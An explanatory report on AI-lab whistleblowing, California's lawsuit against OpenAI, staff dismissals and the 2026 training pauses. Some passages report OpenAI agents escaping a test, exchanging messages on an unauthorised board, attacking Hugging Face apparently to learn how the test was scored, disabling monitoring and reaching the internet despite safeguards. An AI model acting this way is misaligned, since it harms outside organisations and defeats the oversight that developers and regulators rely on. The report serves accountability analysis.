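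OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition covers the Hugging Face attack but would probably exclude an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring. It would also exclude a false report to the Philadelphia police, which Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists among several other incidents involving different companies. None of the changes Constantin describes would raise the fines or protect more people who report.

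### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI. He had cleared its restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico report. In September 2026, he announced a formal investigation of the hack, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI.

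Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit rests on two legal grounds much older than SB 53. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. The second is public nuisance, because he argues that the testing endangers a considerable number of people.

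SB 53 might still matter to such a case, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The older law also does not depend on SB 53's definitions, which did not cover the incident.

California wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue. If it instead counted misled customers, and there were a million of them, the maximum would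 be $5 billion. The order could matter more than either sum, since it could specify how OpenAI tests and monitors its models.

### Who knew, according to the complaint

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group, and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. In the introduction, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and could behave deceptively, removed safeguards during experiments, and failed to follow its own policies. He attributes this knowledge to OpenAI as a whole and names no executive or engineer there. He also quotes current and former employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term.

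Bonta says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are different failures. If someone reported the signs to a manager who ignored them, a protected way to report them to someone else might have helped. If everyone missed them, nobody had anything to report, and OpenAI needed better monitoring. A court could hold the company responsible without deciding which happened, but choosing the right remedy depends on knowing.

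The state has had trouble getting information from OpenAI. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. An OpenAI employee in California who reasonably believes the company broke the Unfair Competition Law is protected for coming forward, but a contracted evaluator with the same evidence is not.

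OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. The 80 incidents are OpenAI's own count of times it lost control, not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations.

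Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations filed a case under the same Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Because the case covers five developers, it answers the objection that one is being singled out, but it names only companies, not the people who made the decisions.

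In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users. The suit seeks to hold Altman personally liable for alleged "reckless and willful conduct", according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that he and OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. To prove this, Florida would need to show which warnings reached him, so the case could reveal more about how warnings travel within OpenAI than a finding against the company alone. It could also lead other chief executives to avoid receiving warnings in writing.

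### When honest disclosure leads to a lawsuit

LawAI calls California's $10,000 retaliation penalty meagre and doubts that it would deter a large developer. Small penalties would also weaken Beri and Baker's proposal to pay AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty. Even at 30%, the top rate the SEC pays, an employee could earn at most $300,000 from one SB 53 violation, which may not make up for losing a career in AI.

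The case for modest fines is that the state depends on companies to describe problems that outsiders can't see. Bonta's suit relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its count of loss-of-control incidents, its October report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's research and disclosures put it at a disadvantage, as Meta's research on teenagers did, because a competitor that had studied and published less would have given Bonta less to use.

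But voluntary disclosure has been unreliable. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other developers often took weeks or months to disclose escapes, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found them.

Whether a developer hides an incident depends on how the penalty for hiding it compares with the cost of admitting it. Suppose an incident leads to $50 million in legal costs whenever it becomes public, and outsiders have a 25% chance of discovering one the company hides. If they discover it, the company also pays a fine for hiding it.

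| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Expected cost of hiding it, with a $1 million fine | Fine needed to make reporting as cheap as hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12.75 million | $150 million |
| 80% | $40.8 million | $12.5 million |

Reporting costs $50 million in both rows, so with a $1 million fine the company is better off hiding the incident. If protected employees raise the chance of discovery to 80%, the fine needed to make reporting the better choice falls by more than 90%, but it is still more than 12 times SB 53's maximum.

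The state could also reduce what a developer loses by reporting an incident, for example by promising not to seek penalties if the report is prompt and complete. Admati and colleagues' warning about discounts would apply if the developer deliberately ran an unsafe test because it expected leniency. A safer promise would cover only penalties, so the company would still have to compensate victims and fix its testing. It would also exclude incidents that followed a warning from the company's own staff. The state could apply that exclusion only if it knew about the warning, so the employee who gave it would have to be willing to come forward.

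## Warnings, dismissals and changes of course inside AI laboratories

Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to promise not to criticise the company to keep shares they had already earned. The rule became public that May, and whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate. OpenAI has since dropped the rule, according to The Information. An employee with most of her savings in OpenAI shares could have lost far more by speaking out than the $10,000 that California can now fine a company for retaliating against her.

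In June 2024, thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* describes the letter as coming from employees of several frontier AI companies. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, and to give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. Later that year, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked OpenAI how it protected whistleblowers, to help them decide whether the federal government should step in.

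OpenAI published its rules for reporting concerns, the *Raising concerns policy*, in October 2024. According to the policy, the company had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, that April. The policy forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously.

Other companies were slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff at AI laboratories, began a campaign in 2025 to get companies to release them. Five of its six target companies had not done so, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent the campaigners a legal demand to stop.

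### Where a warning goes at three companies

OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic has published a policy only for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It handles other misconduct under policies it hasn't released, according to AIWI. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and relies on its parent company Google's code of conduct.

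| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm | Breaches of the safety framework, under the published policy | Breaches of Google's code or policies; Google says internal policies also cover AI safety |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives them | The compliance team, for the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer | A manager, human resources, the ethics office or a helpline |
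| Separate route for reports about executives (score out of 10) | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The scores come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, scored the companies in November 2025, before OpenAI's revision. Google described some of its internal rules to the institute, so its high marks may depend partly on documents that outsiders can't check. Outsiders can confirm the anonymous helpline, which is in Alphabet's *Code of Conduct*. Google applies its own code to temporary staff and contractors as well as employees.

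Anthropic also has an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, according to its *Voluntary commitments*. Engineers there can therefore raise concerns that the safety framework doesn't mention, but the anonymous channel is specifically for breaches of the framework.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has the broadest published scope. An employee can report safety concerns, such as a gap in testing or weak monitoring, without claiming that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives the employee an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, however, it promises to tell her when the review has ended but sets no deadline.

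The review is also narrow, because the compliance team, with help from experts, checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't have to. If executives read a warning about poor monitoring and decided to go ahead anyway, the team could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision and close the matter, even if the decision was bad.

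Two months earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that board members were among the people who can receive reports, but the new policy does not mention a direct way to reach them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, but notes that it describes no appeal and no way for an employee to take a disputed outcome to the board committee. The policy also omits the monthly updates and quarterly board reports that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI may provide them in practice.

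OpenAI's policy is least clear about reports to people outside the company. The Future of Life Institute had asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil society groups when internal channels fail. According to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI answered "Full", but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. The 2026 policy protects reports to public authorities and lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An independent safety organisation isn't a public authority, and this distinction became important in October.

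### Two employees and a release date

Months before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times reporters Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who had seen the messages, reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*.

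According to the full report, republished by DT Next, executives replied to the employees that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

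OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and this supports the employees' complaint. Even a check of one in a hundred of those messages and files would have included 700 of them. But the emails aren't public, so outsiders don't know whether the monitoring the two employees wanted would have covered this test. Noticing the escape also wouldn't have been enough, because someone would still have had to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

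The employees skipped the usual layers of management and emailed this warning to executives, who read the emails and answered them. The obstacle was the release date, as it would be for the heater manager. A hotline would have helped only if it had brought the concern to someone with a reason to delay, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Times report doesn't mention whether either employee tried to reach such a person.

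The reporting also doesn't identify the executives who replied. Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. This describes Brockman's and Stuckey's jobs but isn't evidence that either man dismissed the emails. A court would need the names on the messages to hold anyone personally liable for what they knew.

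OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". In his published comments, he didn't deny that the emails existed or explain the executives' answer. The Times disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI denies the claim.

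### How OpenAI answered outsiders

Security researchers outside OpenAI described a similar response. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems, including employees' Slack conversations. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

In September, Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, found a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Their report sat in OpenAI's reward programme until Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. Pusateri said the company had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised.

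In Wardle's case, a formal reporting channel worked less well than personal contacts. An employee without such contacts might have given up. Both outside teams could also demonstrate the flaws they found, and a demonstrated flaw is much harder to dismiss than an argument that monitoring is inadequate.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

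All three had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Wang had promoted a petition asking the American government to slow frontier development. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier laboratories. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

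OpenAI's investigation apparently began after a leak led to a September article about a new design in its Astra model that made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected that the three safety researchers had passed details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing Signal messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

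The researchers denied leaking to the press and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and kept his managers informed |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
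| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

Wang said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. In an open letter published on 8 October, the three wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could discuss with outside experts. They also feared that OpenAI might use the case to justify ending its work with independent auditors, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

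OpenAI replied hours later, on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express reprinted. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that the industry should keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

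Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI hasn't described the further breach, which may be fair to the researchers but leaves them nothing specific to answer. The researchers can't prove from their own account that nothing else happened. Self-deleting messages make it harder for both sides to prove their case, because the messages could have contained either a leak or an ordinary conversation about safety.

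Both accounts could be partly right. A company that had just asked staff to help outside investigators during an unprecedented incident may not have decided beforehand what staff could share. The researchers' letter describes internal policies that people were still developing during the investigation. A careful employee could then break a rule in good faith, and a manager annoyed by her criticism could decide to enforce it. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material with outsiders but hadn't criticised the company.

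California law would probably not protect everything the researchers did, even if a court accepted their account of events. Their criticism inside OpenAI might be protected if it concerned a legal violation or a catastrophic danger. Their conversations with METR are harder to bring under the law because METR is neither part of OpenAI nor a government agency. This is a problem because AI oversight increasingly relies on outside evaluators, who learn much of what they need from talking to staff.

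In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point to the timing of OpenAI's dismissals. On 12 September, Altman welcomed giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees. About two weeks later, Brockman signed a White House accord on outside auditing, and the dismissals came two days after that. Koch leads AIWI, so he isn't a neutral observer. The timing doesn't show OpenAI's motive, but it shows employees that they may not be able to tell from a public promise of openness which conversations are safe.

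OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, filed a lawsuit in California in June 2026, days before the planned stock market listing of xAI's parent, SpaceX. He alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected the safety of its chatbot, Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

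The complaint blames one manager. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions and rejected the measures Kim proposed. Financial Express describes further allegations:

- Ba told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway".
- Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly.
- Ba tried to avoid a legally required European audit of a coding model by misrepresenting figures, until Musk intervened.
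- Ba dismissed Kim shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders.

If these claims are true, the warning reached Ba, Kim's supervisor, but not the people above him. Kim would have needed a way to reach them without going through Ba, which the cancelled presentation would have provided. OpenAI would need a different remedy, because its executives had already read the emails. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that staff could report to its legal department, human resources or a manager. Its policy wasn't public, and the institute gave it a score of zero on having a separate channel for reports about executives.

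Kim claims in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" it would commit unlawful acts. That wording probably reflects the law he has to use. When xAI dismissed him, SB 53 was not yet in force, and the older California statute described in LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) covers reports of lawbreaking. An outsider therefore can't tell from the complaint whether Kim spoke mostly of lawbreaking or of danger at the time.

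Only one side has given its account. Kim is seeking damages and now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with the same risks. Ba left xAI in February 2026. The best evidence would be what Kim wrote before his dismissal, because he had no lawsuit to support then.

### What staff expect and what companies promise

Individual disputes can't show what most employees think. AIWI says it invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey, and planned to use recruitment methods that would confirm where they worked.

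Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, report that every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They give no sample size, so it is unclear how widely other employees share this view. If ten randomly chosen employees all gave one of these answers, as many as a quarter of their colleagues could still plausibly disagree, compared with about 3% if a hundred did.

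The respondents probably weren't a random sample either, since people who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey may already be worried about safety or doubtful of officials. The result is still a useful warning to governments, because these people are the most likely to have something to report. It fits the broader finding that employees stay silent when they expect no one to act, but it measures their confidence in government, not in their managers.

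In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI rated what twelve companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores them on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. One group of criteria, called risk culture, covers whether staff can speak up, the example leaders set and how aware staff are of risks. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, and the chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%.

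xAI's score and Kim's allegations may not contradict each other, though they are hard to reconcile. Stelling and colleagues rated written commitments, which they acknowledge may not match what companies do. A company can describe a good safety culture in a document that a manager ignores.

The ratings also cover whether companies have people whose job is to challenge management's decisions. Seven companies scored 10% or less on this measure. OpenAI scored 50% because its Safety Advisory Group can question a launch, but its leaders can decide without the group. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail. Anthropic scored 49% for governance overall, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%.

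Google DeepMind looks very different in the Future of Life Institute's ratings, where Google had the highest average score of any company for its whistleblowing rules, at 4.9 out of 10. The institute rated how Google handles reports, while SaferAI rated DeepMind's safety framework. A company could have a good hotline for employees and a safety framework that leaves it unclear who must act on their reports.

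### The pauses of 2026

AI companies made several expensive changes of course between August and October 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Times report covers OpenAI's September decisions.

| Time | Company | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
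| August | Anthropic | Stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into other organisations during tests |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models | New safeguards failed to keep a model off the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own researchers raised security concerns |

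None of these accounts mentions a fine. California announced its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI in November, so any penalty from that case would come long after the pauses.

The threat of a fine can influence a company, but the fines in SB 53 are too small to explain much here, because delaying a new model by even a week could cost OpenAI far more than the maximum fine for one violation.

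### Why the companies changed course

The incidents themselves are the best-supported explanation. Each of the first three decisions followed a specific failure, and OpenAI's earlier conduct allows a rough comparison. Its executives kept to the schedule when two employees warned about poor monitoring in testing, but the company stopped some of its training after the agents had attacked another company. The executives may have changed their minds about the danger or simply found it much harder to deny.

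But an incident also brings other pressures. The attack on Hugging Face left OpenAI with an outside victim, hostile headlines, worried staff and the prospect of lawsuits, all within a few weeks. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone how much effect each had.

Publicity must have played some part, since a company whose failures are already in the news has more to lose from another failure. But the story about the two ignored emails can't have caused the September pause or the shelved release, because it reported both. OpenAI may have known that reporters were asking questions, but its own review had also found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

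Some direct evidence suggests that pressure from staff can change company decisions. The Times attributes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns from OpenAI's researchers, which executives apparently heeded at considerable cost. Three days after the shelving, OpenAI dismissed three other researchers. The two decisions may be consistent, because a company can act on a technical finding and still punish people for how they share information. Someone at OpenAI deciding whether to report a problem would have seen both within a week.

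Employees can also put pressure on a company by leaving. David Robinson left OpenAI after more than three years working on safety transparency and criticised it for fixing problems only after they emerged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He said he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible. OpenAI lost an experienced critic who might have been more useful inside the company.

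The case that customers influenced the pause is weaker. The Times report mentions no customer who demanded one. A business that lets agents work on its computers has good reason to worry about agents that escape, and could ask for proof of better controls or switch to another supplier. But customers also want better models quickly, so they could push for a pause or against one.

Legal liability is a more plausible explanation than the fines in SB 53 suggest. Organisations that OpenAI's agents had attacked could seek damages from the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), written by critics of the restructuring.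 A director who knew of that duty and had read about the attack would have had a personal reason to ask for a pause, but there is no public evidence that any director asked for one.

Anthropic's pause is weak evidence against explanations that apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic has different leaders and a different legal structure, but it also paused after incidents in testing. This suggests that the incidents were the cause, although both companies were facing the same public alarm by then. Minutes of the meetings would be better evidence than any of this, and California's suit might eventually produce some.

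### Warnings that never became public

Leaks usually come from people whose warnings failed. An employee whose manager fixed the problem has no reason to call a reporter and usually isn't allowed to. If OpenAI's staff raised 50 concerns about testing before the Hugging Face attack and executives acted on 48, the Times could still have published the same story about the other two.

Lawsuits have a similar bias, because they come from people who lost their jobs, and their lawyers choose the facts that fit the statute. Company statements are biased in the opposite direction. When OpenAI says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, it may believe so, but the claim depends on its own judgement of why it dismissed each person.

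Outsiders learned about the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to launch the model publicly. If researchers had persuaded executives to abandon it six months earlier, when few outsiders knew it existed, nobody would have counted it as a success for internal warnings. Nor would anyone have counted a test that someone redesigned before any agent could escape. The public record therefore can't show whether laboratories usually listen to their staff, even if every story in it is accurate.

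Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, and how long each answer took. The Future of Life Institute looked for regular tracking of this kind, including cases of retaliation, and gave a zero to all eight companies it rated. Totals alone could be misleading, since staff may raise more concerns at a laboratory they trust than at a worse one. An outside assessor would need to read a sample of the concerns and answers, and talk to the people who raised the concerns without putting their jobs at risk.
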